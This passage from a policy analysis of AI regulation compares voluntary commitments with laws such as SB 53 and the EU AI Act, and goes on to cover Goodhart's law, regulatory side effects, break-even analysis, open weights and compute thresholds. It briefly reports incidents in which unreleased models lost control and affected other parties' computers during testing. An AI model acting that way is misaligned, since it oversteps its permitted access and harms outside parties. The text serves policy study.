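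These are serious reasons, and they are close to the theory that competition erodes caution. Still, a promise could not hold Anthropic to the rule, because Anthropic wrote it, judged whether it still made sense, and replaced it when keeping it became too great a burden. A company bound by a legal duty has the same reasons to want a change, but it has to persuade a legislature or a court. If the law also binds its rivals, the company has much less reason to want the change.

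Promises do have advantages. A company can write one in weeks and fit it to models that outsiders have never seen, whereas more than two years passed between the EU's agreement on the AI Act and the start of enforcement against developers. Some laws make companies' promises enforceable. California's SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it has published, and the state can penalise it if it doesn't. But the developer may amend the framework, even to promise less, provided it publishes the new version with a justification.

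The EU has a similar arrangement. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents. A developer that doesn't sign the code, or withdraws its signature, still has to show in another way that it meets the AI Act's requirements.

| Lever | Status in December 2026 | Main duty or promise | Link most in doubt |
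|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's powers | Enforceable since 2 August; requests for information sent | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents | Information and staff |
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Size of the penalty |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Largely the same as in California | No record yet |
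| Illinois SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | Annual audit | No record yet |
| White House Accord | Signed on 29 September; voluntary | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | Sanction |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.0 since February; voluntary | Roadmaps and risk reports | Authority, since Anthropic can rewrite it |

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Even if the first five links hold, the sixth can fail because companies change the wrong thing. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Central banks had noticed that the amount of money in the economy moved with spending and prices, so they tried to steer the economy by targeting that amount. Banks and their customers then moved business into forms that the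 official measure did not count. The measure was still easy to read, but it no longer tracked spending and prices. This failure of a proxy is now usually called Goodhart's law.

Robert Lucas, another economist, gave a more general explanation in 1976. Economists then predicted the effects of a new policy from relationships they had estimated under the old one. For example, past figures showed lower unemployment when inflation was higher, which suggested that a government could raise employment by raising inflation. Lucas objected that such relationships depend on people's expectations and plans. Once a government raises inflation on purpose, workers and employers expect it and build it into wages, and the extra jobs disappear, even though the old figures were correct for the earlier policy.

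A small invented case shows how both problems could affect a rule on safety testing. Suppose the number of serious incidents a developer causes in a year depends on how many days it spends testing its models and how many days it spends repairing the faults it finds:

incidents = 12 − 0.02 × testing days − 0.08 × repair days

Before there is any rule, every developer spends one day on repairs for each day of testing. Each day of testing prevents 0.02 incidents a year and each day of repairs prevents 0.08, but officials see only the testing. To them, each extra day of testing appears to prevent 0.10 incidents, five times its real effect. They find a company that tests for 40 days and has 8 incidents a year, and they require it to test for 80, expecting incidents to fall to 4. But the company has a safety budget of 80 days in total, so it now spends all of them on testing and none on repairs.

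| | Testing days | Repair days | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| What officials expect | 80 | 80 | 4 |
| What happens | 80 | 0 | 10.4 |

The company complies fully, but harm rises. In Goodhart's terms, testing days were a good proxy for care until the law made them a target. Lucas would add that the figure of 0.10 reflected the companies' habit of matching repairs to tests, and that the rule gave them a reason to drop the habit. Testing itself still works, since incidents would have fallen to 7.2 if the company had kept up its 40 days of repairs. The rule was not an intervention in Woodward's sense, because it changed repairs as well as testing, and both affect harm.

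To avoid this problem, officials need to know what the company will do when the rule takes effect, which depends on its budget, its deadlines and what inspectors can see. They can't learn this by collecting more data from the years before the rule. In this example, an official who knew about the fixed budget could have predicted the outcome and required repairs as well as tests. Inspectors can also vary what they examine, so that a company can't neglect everything else to prepare for one known measure. Both remedies are harder for staff than counting days.

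### Models that never reach the market

Many legal duties begin when a company releases a product. This makes sense for most goods, since a toaster in the factory endangers few people, and it helps officials that a release is public and has a date. But loss of control of an AI model can begin before release. Suppose a company starts using a powerful model internally in January and sells a weaker version from June. A duty triggered by release would cover only the weaker model.

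Asked about companies that call their own systems very dangerous, Virkkunen said they should not put such systems on the market, according to cash.ch. A developer could follow this advice and still use such a system inside the company, with access to the internet and to its own code.

The summer's incidents have made this question urgent in European law. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) think the exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, also warn that current rules do not apply to this phase. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He describes the AI Act as product legislation, built around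 concepts such as "placing on the market", which fit badly when an unreleased model has already affected somebody else's computers.

The Commission disagrees with the critics. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce serious risks lasts from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier says the Commission can act against any developer from the testing phase onward if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. People familiar with the Commission's plans argued more narrowly to Bloomberg that even if the research itself is exempt, the incidents could show that the companies failed to assess risks properly.

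That narrower argument may be easier to defend, because it relies on a duty that developers of marketed models undoubtedly have, but it would be less useful against a company that does not release its best model. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the matter as open. Until a court decides, the AI Office cannot be sure that the first step in using its legal powers will work for unreleased models.

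A legislature could remove the doubt by choosing an earlier trigger, such as the start of a large training run or the first time a model gets access to the internet. But nobody outside the company sees these events. An agency would have to learn of them through notifications, inspections and whistleblowers, so a law that clarified its authority would also make it more dependent on getting reliable information. SB 53 takes a modest step in this direction by requiring large developers to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state therefore learns how a company assesses the risk from a model it has not released, but cannot tell from the summary whether that assessment is correct.

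### Limits of jurisdiction

A government's authority also ends somewhere on the map. The Commission can put pressure on American and Chinese developers mainly because they want European customers. A developer has a financial reason to stay and comply as long as

profit from European sales > cost of complying with European rules

This gives the EU considerable influence over companies that sell everywhere, but very little over a company with no European business to lose. Stricter rules can therefore weaken that influence if they make compliance so expensive that a company prefers to leave the European market.

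A foreign government can also make a regulator's powers less effective. The New Indian Express reports that the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model following American export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. The AI Office had the authority to supervise Anthropic but could not examine the model while Washington controlled access. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could increase the tension. The threat of a fine is weaker if companies expect their government to retaliate on their behalf.

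Virkkunen wants to pursue common rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, arguing that such incidents often cross borders. For now, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred and which affected Europe. Regnier's claim that the Commission has authority over testing depends on whether Europe was affected. If a model attacks only American companies during a test, and its developer never offers it in Europe, the Commission would have no clear basis for acting even under his reading of the law.

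## Costs and side effects of acting

Even a law that every company obeys can do more harm than good. Officials trying to foresee an AI rule's side effects can start by asking what would cause each one, because different causes call for different remedies. For instance, simpler forms reduce the cost of paperwork but won't keep a company from moving abroad.

### How side effects arise

The most visible side effect is the cost of compliance, the money and time people spend obeying a rule. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) reports that Americans spent just under 3% of national income complying with environmental rules. An example for AI is the laboratory trial with 153 novices, which cost $1.9 million. If a law required such a trial before every release, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend about 0.01% of it on each trial, while a start-up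 with $10 million would spend 19%.

A rule can also deprive people of something useful. Banning asbestos prevents cancers, but asbestos was the ideal lining for brake pads, and Wiener notes that losing it might cause more deaths on the road. In AI, the filters on a biology assistant may block legitimate researchers, and *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* could not confirm that the filters it examined avoided this. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks" because regulation would delay progress that brings extraordinary benefits. That objection is strong against halting AI development but weak against requiring sellers of genetic material to check their customers, since such checks hardly slow AI.

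People also respond to rules, and the American fuel economy standards had at least three side effects of this kind. Esty, in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, summarises a study of them by John Graham. The standards applied only to new cars and made them more expensive, so people had a reason to keep their old, thirstier cars for longer. Some of the driving therefore moved to cars that the rule did not cover. Efficient cars were also cheaper to run, so their owners drove more. If a car uses 20% less fuel per mile and its owner drives 10% further, fuel use falls by only 12%:

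0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88

Offsetting behaviour occurs when people respond to a measure in a way that cancels part of its effect. A measure can also create a new risk. For example, manufacturers made cars smaller to meet fuel economy standards, and people in smaller cars are more likely to die in a crash.

AI rules could have similar effects. If a developer published a model's parameters before a rule took effect, people can go on using that model without the new safeguards, as they can with the old car. Offsetting behaviour would occur if users checked a model's answers less carefully because a regulator had approved it.

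Finally, a measure can concentrate power. When American export control orders made the EU wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model, one government was in effect deciding whether another's regulator could examine it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers control over AI chips and data centres a promising way to govern AI, but warns that governments could use it to infringe civil liberties, prop up the powerful and entrench authoritarian regimes. Monitoring who uses computing power also threatens privacy and can leak commercial secrets. The paper recommends excluding consumer hardware as far as possible and periodically reviewing which technologies the controls cover.

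### Trading one risk for another

In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), Graham and Wiener developed a method for comparing the risk a measure is meant to reduce (the "target risk") with the "countervailing risks" it creates. They distinguish four cases by whether the new risk is of the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. The AI examples in this table are hypothetical.

| | Same people | Different people |
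|---|---|---|
| Same type of risk | Risk offset: a mandatory report on a model's dangerous abilities teaches attackers how to use them | Risk transfer: checks on sales in one state drive attackers to the next |
| Different type of risk | Risk substitution: a filter against bioweapons delays a vaccine for an ordinary disease | Risk transformation: a limit on exports leaves clinics abroad without a diagnostic tool |

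Airbags show why it matters who bears the new risk. By 1997, according to figures from the American road safety agency that Wiener cites, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, a ratio of about 79 to 1. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, a ratio of about 5 to 1. Many people would find passenger airbags hard to accept even at a much better ratio, because they protected adults while endangering children.

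A manufacturer can make airbags inflate less forcefully. They then kill fewer children and save fewer adults, so this only exchanges one risk for the other. A "smart" airbag that adjusts to the passenger could reduce both. Wiener calls such improvements "risk-superior" and considers them the best long-term answer. Until they exist, he wants regulators to maximise

reduction in the target risk − increase in countervailing risks

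while also counting the cost of the analysis itself. He rejects the rule "do no harm", because nearly every useful measure has some side effect, and he equally rejects ignoring side effects. He is no enemy of regulation. He thinks it almost certain that three decades of American risk regulation had helped more than they hurt, and he warns that people exaggerate some countervailing risks. Workers who remove asbestos face dangers, for example, but they would also face some in another job, and only the difference counts. A developer that threatens to leave a country because of a safety rule should likewise have to show that it would otherwise have stayed.

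Regulators often overlook countervailing risks that fall outside their mandate or on people who have no voice in the decision. An agency accountable for AI accidents will hear about every accident, but not about a patient who died because a useful system came to market a year late. Graham and Wiener advise officials to "treat the 'whole patient'". Esty finds this too abstract to be useful and prefers Stephen Breyer's proposal for a small group of experts with authority over several agencies.

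Environmentalists worried, with some reason, that opponents of regulation would use this kind of analysis to block it. Esty describes a Republican proposal from the 1990s that would have required an analysis under 23 criteria for every rule that affected more than 100 people or cost more than $1 million. An AI agency under such a requirement would spend much of its time on paperwork, and models would change before it finished.

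### Break-even analysis and Circular A-4

Officials can't subtract one risk from another if they can't estimate the reduction, but they can use break-even analysis to calculate how large the reduction would have to be to justify the measure's cost. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the example of a rule that protects rivers and streams and costs $105 million a year. Officials may be able to agree on whether cleaner water is worth more than that, even if nobody knows its exact value.

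Suppose that an AI rule costs $2 billion a year and is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. It breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of the catastrophe by

$2 billion / $1,000 billion = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points

A fall in the probability from 1% to 0.8% would be enough for the rule to break even. If the probability is only 0.1% to begin with, the rule can't break even, because eliminating the risk entirely would lower the probability by only 0.1 percentage points.

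American agencies do such calculations under Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's 2003 instructions for weighing the costs and benefits of regulation. John Graham, who then ran the White House office that reviews new rules, explained in *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis* that it applied to economically significant rules, generally those with an annual effect of $100 million or more. The Biden administration replaced the circular in November 2023. On 31 January 2025, the White House (2025) issued an order revoking the new version and reinstating the old one, and Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, confirms that the 2003 text is back in use.

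Which version of the guidance applies matters a great deal for distant catastrophes, because agencies discount future harm, counting it for less the later it comes. The 2003 guidance used a standard rate of 7% a year and accepted lower rates, such as 3%, in some cases. The 2023 draft proposed 1.7%. Suppose a government makes a one-time payment of $2 billion now to prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe that would otherwise happen in 50 years.

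| Discount rate | Present value of the harm | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $34 billion | 5.9 percentage points |
| 3% | $228 billion | 0.9 percentage points |
| 1.7% | $430 billion | 0.5 percentage points |

At a 7% discount rate, the same measure has to be almost 13 times as effective to justify its cost as it does at 1.7%. Cordes, who reviewed the draft for the government, thought 1.7% might be too low and suggested a default of around 3%. The 2003 version also focuses on costs and benefits to people in the United States and reports effects on everyone else separately. In a worldwide catastrophe, its main analysis would therefore count about one victim in 25.

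Under the 2025 order's ten-for-one rule, an agency that issues a new regulation must also identify ten old ones for elimination. If some of the ten were preventing harm, the harm from eliminating them counts against any new AI rule.

### When wide estimates still settle the choice

Suppose now that the $2 billion rule has a side effect. It slows down the AI systems that find and repair faults in software, and so raises the yearly probability of a $200 billion cyberattack. Let r be the fall in the probability of the catastrophe and s the rise in the probability of the cyberattack. The rule is worth having if

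r × $1,000 billion > $2 billion + s × $200 billion

If s is 0.5 percentage points, the side effect costs $1 billion a year and the rule has to lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.3 points instead of 0.2. If experts can say only that s lies somewhere between 0 and 2 points, the break-even point lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Their estimates of r may still be good enough:

| Estimates of r, in percentage points a year | Decision |
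|---|---|
| 0.7 to 5 | Adopt the rule, even with the largest side effect |
| 0.01 to 0.15 | Reject it, even with no side effect |
| 0.1 to 2 | The estimates do not settle it |

In the second row, the highest estimate is 15 times the lowest, but officials can still decide because the whole range lies below the break-even point. More research on r would waste money in that case. In the third row, more research on either r or s could be worth a lot.

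A government that can't wait might choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the result it gets and the best it could have had. With s at 0.5 and r between 0.1 and 2, adopting the rule loses at most $2 billion a year, while rejecting it forgoes as much as $17 billion, so the government should adopt it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies this method to 13 possible states of the world to set how a developer divides its computing power among research, safety and customers before anyone knows how productive safety work will be. The method's weakness is that the choice of states can decide the outcome. If someone adds a state in which the rule raises the risk of catastrophe by 2 points, adopting it could lose $23 billion, and the government should then reject it.

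Break-even analysis also fails if the harm has no upper limit. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely it is that he exists. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any rule that lowers its probability by any amount breaks even, and so does the opposite rule if someone can think of a way it might help.

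*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) avoids infinities but still finds that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk. This holds even with probabilities of 1%, which the paper uses to represent the low estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But the calculation compares risky AI with a world where this spending guarantees a good outcome. No government can buy that certainty, so the 10% is the value of a perfect measure and doesn't show how much to spend on a licensing law that might remove a small part of the risk.

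*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* explains that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein does not insist on cost-benefit analysis where a catastrophe is possible. He asks only that regulators choose the least costly means to their ends. The Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, similarly holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against irreversible damage. Requiring cost-effectiveness helps a government choose between two measures with the same aim, but the government still has to decide how much safety to aim for.

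### The dispute over open weights

Limits on openly released models could have almost every side effect described so far. A developer releases a model openly by publishing the model's parameters, or weights. A government could forbid this for some models, delay it, or allow it only after certain tests.

Supporters of limits on publishing model weights argue that the limits reduce misuse, because a developer that publishes the weights can no longer close an attacker's account or correct a fault for all users at once. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Publication is also irreversible. A government can later allow a release it has blocked, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

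As with licensing, a limit prevents little misuse if attackers can use a substitute, such as an equally capable model that another developer has already published. A limit therefore helps most with the first model that has a dangerous ability, and only until somebody else publishes a model that has it too.

Opponents argue that limits concentrate control. If people can use the best models only through a few companies, those companies decide who gets access, at what price and for what purposes, and a government can influence all of them by pressuring a handful of executives. The delay in testing Mythos supports this argument. If Anthropic had published the weights, the EU's AI Office could have run the model on its own computers without waiting, although everyone else could have run it too.

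They also argue that limits weaken defence. Outside researchers can study a model's inner workings only if they have its weights, and a hospital may want to search its own software for faults without sending confidential data to another company. Suppose that attackers make 100 attempts a year and 20% succeed. A limit reduces the attempts to 80. It does no good if the loss of defensive tools raises the success rate to 25%:

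100 × 0.20 = 80 × 0.25 = 20

A limit on AI use that stops a fifth of attacks can be useless if it also makes defenders slightly worse at stopping the rest. This trade-off probably differs between fields. Software defenders can use the same model as the attacker to find and repair a fault, sometimes within days. A model that helps someone design a virus may also help others design a vaccine, but they still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine.

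Neither side has measured enough to settle this argument. The trial with 153 novices is relevant because its participants used models without the usual filters, much as an attacker with published weights would. But its result was inconclusive, and it did not examine defenders.

The people who would lose access may also go unheard, because they include students, small companies and researchers in many countries, who are hard to organise. Companies that sell access to their own models are few and would gain from losing free competitors, so a regulator should be a little suspicious if they support the limits.

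A general ban on open weights is hard to defend on this evidence. A better case can be made for delaying the release of a model that, in tests, has greatly helped people do dangerous biological work, while giving vetted researchers early access. This might reduce the target risk without adding much to other risks. But somebody would have to choose the researchers, so the objection about control still partly applies.

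### Friedman's doubt about predicting responses

All these calculations assume that officials can roughly predict how people will respond to a rule, which Friedman doubts. Corcoran sets out the argument on Econlib in three steps:

1. What people deliberately do depends on how they interpret their circumstances.
2. How they interpret their circumstances depends on the ideas they already hold.
3. Those ideas differ from person to person, and officials have their own.

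Even the order in which people meet ideas matters. Friedman imagines a girl who reads Marx at 14 and the libertarian novelist Ayn Rand at 18, and another who reads them in the opposite order. At 22 they have read the same books but may hold very different views of society. Two developers could respond just as differently to a rule requiring 30 days of testing. One might treat 30 days as the most anyone can ask of it, while the other might expect stricter rules and start hiring more testers.

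Friedman argues that statistics cannot solve this problem, because people's ideas have a logic of their own and are not random noise. He is partly right. If organisations depart from a forecast independently of one another, the error in predicting their average response shrinks with the square root of their number. For 1,000 laboratories, it falls to about 3% of the typical error for a single laboratory, but for ten frontier developers it falls only to about 32%. If they all share an idea that officials have missed, averaging does not remove the resulting error. Forecasts of how frontier developers will respond are therefore especially unreliable because there are so few developers, not because their ideas vary more than other people's.

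Critics object that Friedman never shows these differences to be a major source of policy failure, compared with familiar problems such as missing data, poor measurement and biased researchers. This matters because better research can reduce those problems, but nobody could do much about the differences Friedman describes. The cases in this section mostly favour the critics. An economist could have predicted that people would drive more once driving became cheaper, and Corcoran himself, replying to a reader, mentions the rule that people buy less of something when its price rises. Kleiman misjudged prisons because he had not compared the punishment for burglary with the proceeds, which he could have done in 1979.

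Another objection is that the doubt applies equally to doing nothing. In the comments on Econlib, a reader called Frank asked how anyone who accepts Friedman's argument could support legalising drugs, since nobody could foresee the consequences of that either. Corcoran answered that the burden of proof falls on people who claim to understand a problem and know how to solve it, and that someone who admits ignorance and leaves things alone makes no such claim. Frank replied that this would protect any existing arrangement, including a war on drugs that earlier officials had started without that understanding.

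Frank has the stronger argument, at least for AI. A burden of proof doesn't make inaction safe, because without intervention companies will keep releasing new models and people will respond to them in ways that are just as hard to predict.

Corcoran later gave a better answer. Friedman allows arguments about how well whole systems tend to work, which don't require anyone to predict the effects of a particular policy. Friedman himself prefers "exitocracy", a system that lets people easily leave arrangements that don't suit them. A customer who dislikes one company's chatbot can switch to another, and nobody has to predict which one he will choose. But people can't leave a pandemic, so exit offers very little protection against the worst harms that theories of AI risk describe.

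## Compute thresholds judged by the four criteria

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The European Union and several American states have enacted such thresholds. They determine which developers must test their models, report on them or protect them from theft, and they exempt other developers from most of that work. They do not limit how much compute a developer may use.

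### The lines in law

The 6 in the rule of thumb for training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) covers two steps. To predict a token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

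and a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens takes

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU's main threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, which falls between the training compute of the two models. The smaller model would also have crossed it if its developer had trained it on 24 trillion tokens.

| Law | Line in FLOP | Revenue test | What follows above the line | Status in December 2026 |
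|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the Commission's guidelines interpret it | 10²³, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | None | The model normally counts as general-purpose: documentation, copyright policy | Duties apply; guidelines not binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ | None | Presumption of "systemic risk": testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
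| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Reports to the federal government | Revoked |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year for the fuller duties | Incident reports; for large developers, a public safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year for the fuller duties | Largely as in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

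The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains both European lines. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* gives the New York figures, which are the same as California's according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that Illinois SB 315, whose requirements are similar to California's, also takes effect at the start of 2027.

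The thresholds differ because legislators chose different levels of caution. When the EU chose 10²⁵ FLOP and the Biden administration chose 10²⁶, the largest existing models had used roughly 10²⁵. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that at the end of 2024, around 20 models appeared to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and no known model exceeded 10²⁶. Advocates of international agreements disagree even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a level above which training would be forbidden, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Nobody has measured a point at which models become dangerous, so legislators have little basis for choosing between figures a thousandfold apart.

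### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as the best first filter available, an easy way to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. They argue that because the figure is available before training, a regulator can ask early for precautions such as protection against theft. They also argue that, with a given training method, a developer can't use much less compute without getting a worse model, and that compute tracks cost. By their rough estimate, renting the chips for a final training run costs $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million at 10²⁶, so a high threshold exempts students and most start-ups.

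Outsiders can also check compute without seeing the training data or the model's design, because large training runs need a great deal of equipment. An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week does about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. To reach 10²⁵, a developer needs

10²⁵ / (1.9 × 10²⁰) ≈ 53,000 chip-weeks

or about 4,000 such chips for three months. Newer chips are faster, but a run of this size still needs a data centre, and the company that owns the data centre knows how much its customer used. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* makes the same case for chips in general: officials can detect and count them, sellers can refuse to supply them, and very few companies make the advanced ones.

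The other candidates for a first filter are worse than compute in at least one important respect. Tests of a model's abilities are more informative about its risks, but nobody can run them before the model exists. Parameters are easy to count, but some designs use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. The number of users becomes known only after release. "Effective compute" adjusts for better algorithms by estimating how much compute an older method would have needed for the same performance, but researchers have not agreed on which performance to measure.

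Heim and Koessler match the strength of a duty to the quality of the measure that triggers it. A crude measure should trigger duties that cost developers little and that a regulator can later lift, such as notification and testing. The test results should then determine which costly safeguards the developer needs. Environmental agencies do something similar when they measure a contaminant's concentration first and carry out a full risk assessment only if it is too high.

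Using a higher compute threshold to choose which models to test can save considerable money. The Stack reports that the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. Running a $1.9 million trial like the one with 153 novices on each would cost about $380 million. Running it only on the 20 or so models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024 would have cost about $38 million.

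Compute is a little harder to observe than this suggests, because someone has to decide which operations count. After the main training run, called pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model by training it further on smaller, specially chosen data. The AI Act counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because developers fine-tune the same model many times and fine-tuning usually took much less compute. It typically took about 1% as much as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general-purpose model. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training and 1.5 × 10²⁴ on fine-tuning. The total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ is above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵, but the model would fall below it if only pre-training counted.

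Regulators also depend on the developer's own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical check that reported compute is accurate or that a developer has disclosed all its relevant training runs. Data centre owners could provide such a check, but a large developer may own the data centre.

### How well compute predicts danger

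Compute is connected to risk through two intermediate steps. More compute generally lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Researchers have found regular relationships between the two, known as scaling laws. Lower loss usually goes with greater ability, and greater ability can mean greater risk. Each connection is imperfect, and the imperfections accumulate. If the correlation at every step were 0.8 and each quantity depended only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be

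0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk (0.51² ≈ 0.26). These figures are invented, because nobody has measured the last correlation. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk themselves. They add that a more capable model may fail less often while people rely on it for more important things, and that data to show which effect is larger do not exist.

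Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, made the best-known case against the thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) summarises her view as being that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Pistillo and Villalobos quote her observation that many techniques greatly improve a model without adding to its training compute, so thresholds do not account for them. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what a threshold is for. They argue that if a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer can end the resulting duties by showing that it is harmless.

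This reply deals only with models that the filter should not have caught. A second stage of testing can clear those, but it can't find dangerous models that the filter let through, because nobody is required to test them. Someone who defends compute as a first filter therefore has to show that few dangerous models fall below the threshold, which is much harder than showing that large models tend to be more capable.

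The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. But it has to learn about the model first, and a threshold is supposed to identify risky models without a search.

Later work has mostly supported Hooker on the facts and Heim and Koessler on what to do about them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) objects that models for text, images and other media use very different amounts of compute, and that training compute does not measure how widely people use a model. It concludes that compute thresholds should not be used alone and, if legislators use them at all, may work best as an initial filter. Ansari goes further and argues that training compute does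 not determine the capability of the most advanced models. His evidence is that developers now have other ways to make models more capable, which shows that capability depends less on training compute than it did, but not how much less.

Improvements made after pre-training were already important in 2024. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that they can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the upper end, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵, twice the EU's threshold. Heim and Koessler expected larger models to benefit too, so the ranking of models would stay roughly the same. A ranking is enough for officials to find the most capable models, but not to find every model that could help someone make a weapon.

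Specialised biological tools are the clearest case of a risk that compute thresholds miss. They generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and their abilities depend much more on data quality. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether even this made sense, partly because so many laboratories could afford to cross it.

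### A fixed line drifts in two directions

Researchers keep finding training methods that need less compute for the same result, a trend known as improving algorithmic efficiency. If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor g each year, a model as good as one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take

10²⁵ / gᵗ

after t years.

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years |
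|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |

Chips also become cheaper. The amount of computation that a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years, according to the estimate Heim and Koessler use. With a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, the $7 million training run would cost about $400,000 after two years:

$7 million / (9 × 1.94) ≈ $0.4 million

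A developer could then build the model for the price of a house, using far less compute than the threshold. If serious danger began at 10²⁵ in the first year, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of nine to mark the same danger in the third year.

There is an equally good argument for raising it. The AI Act is concerned with models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and the compute behind the largest models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. To keep its position relative to them, the line would have to rise in two years to

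10²⁵ × 4² = 1.6 × 10²⁶

This is more than 140 times the 1.1 × 10²⁴ needed to keep the level of danger constant. Heim and Koessler conclude from the Act's wording that the EU should follow the most advanced models, though they list reasons for both raising and lowering the threshold.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the theory of AI risk that the law is meant to serve. For misuse, the threshold should track a fixed level of ability, because a virus is just as deadly whether the model that helped design it is the best in the world or three years old. The threshold should therefore fall as that level takes less compute to reach, unless defences improve just as quickly. If the concern is losing control of a system with unprecedented abilities, the threshold should rise to keep the focus on models that go beyond all earlier ones. Neither approach is much use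 against gradual disempowerment, which depends on how far people hand over their work and decisions, and they may hand them to cheap models with modest abilities.

So far, the EU has not changed its threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would soon cross the threshold, which dates from 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and governments. In September, Ansari still gave the figure as 10²⁵.

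### Loopholes and compute at the point of use

Pistillo and Villalobos examine four ways a developer might get a more capable model than its counted compute suggests. It can fine-tune a smaller model heavily, reuse what another model has learned, enlarge an existing model instead of starting from scratch, or use more compute each time the model answers a question. Many developers do these things to save money, so a gap in the law can grow without anybody trying to evade it. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to account for the compute saved, for instance by assuming that reuse can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. They concede that such estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

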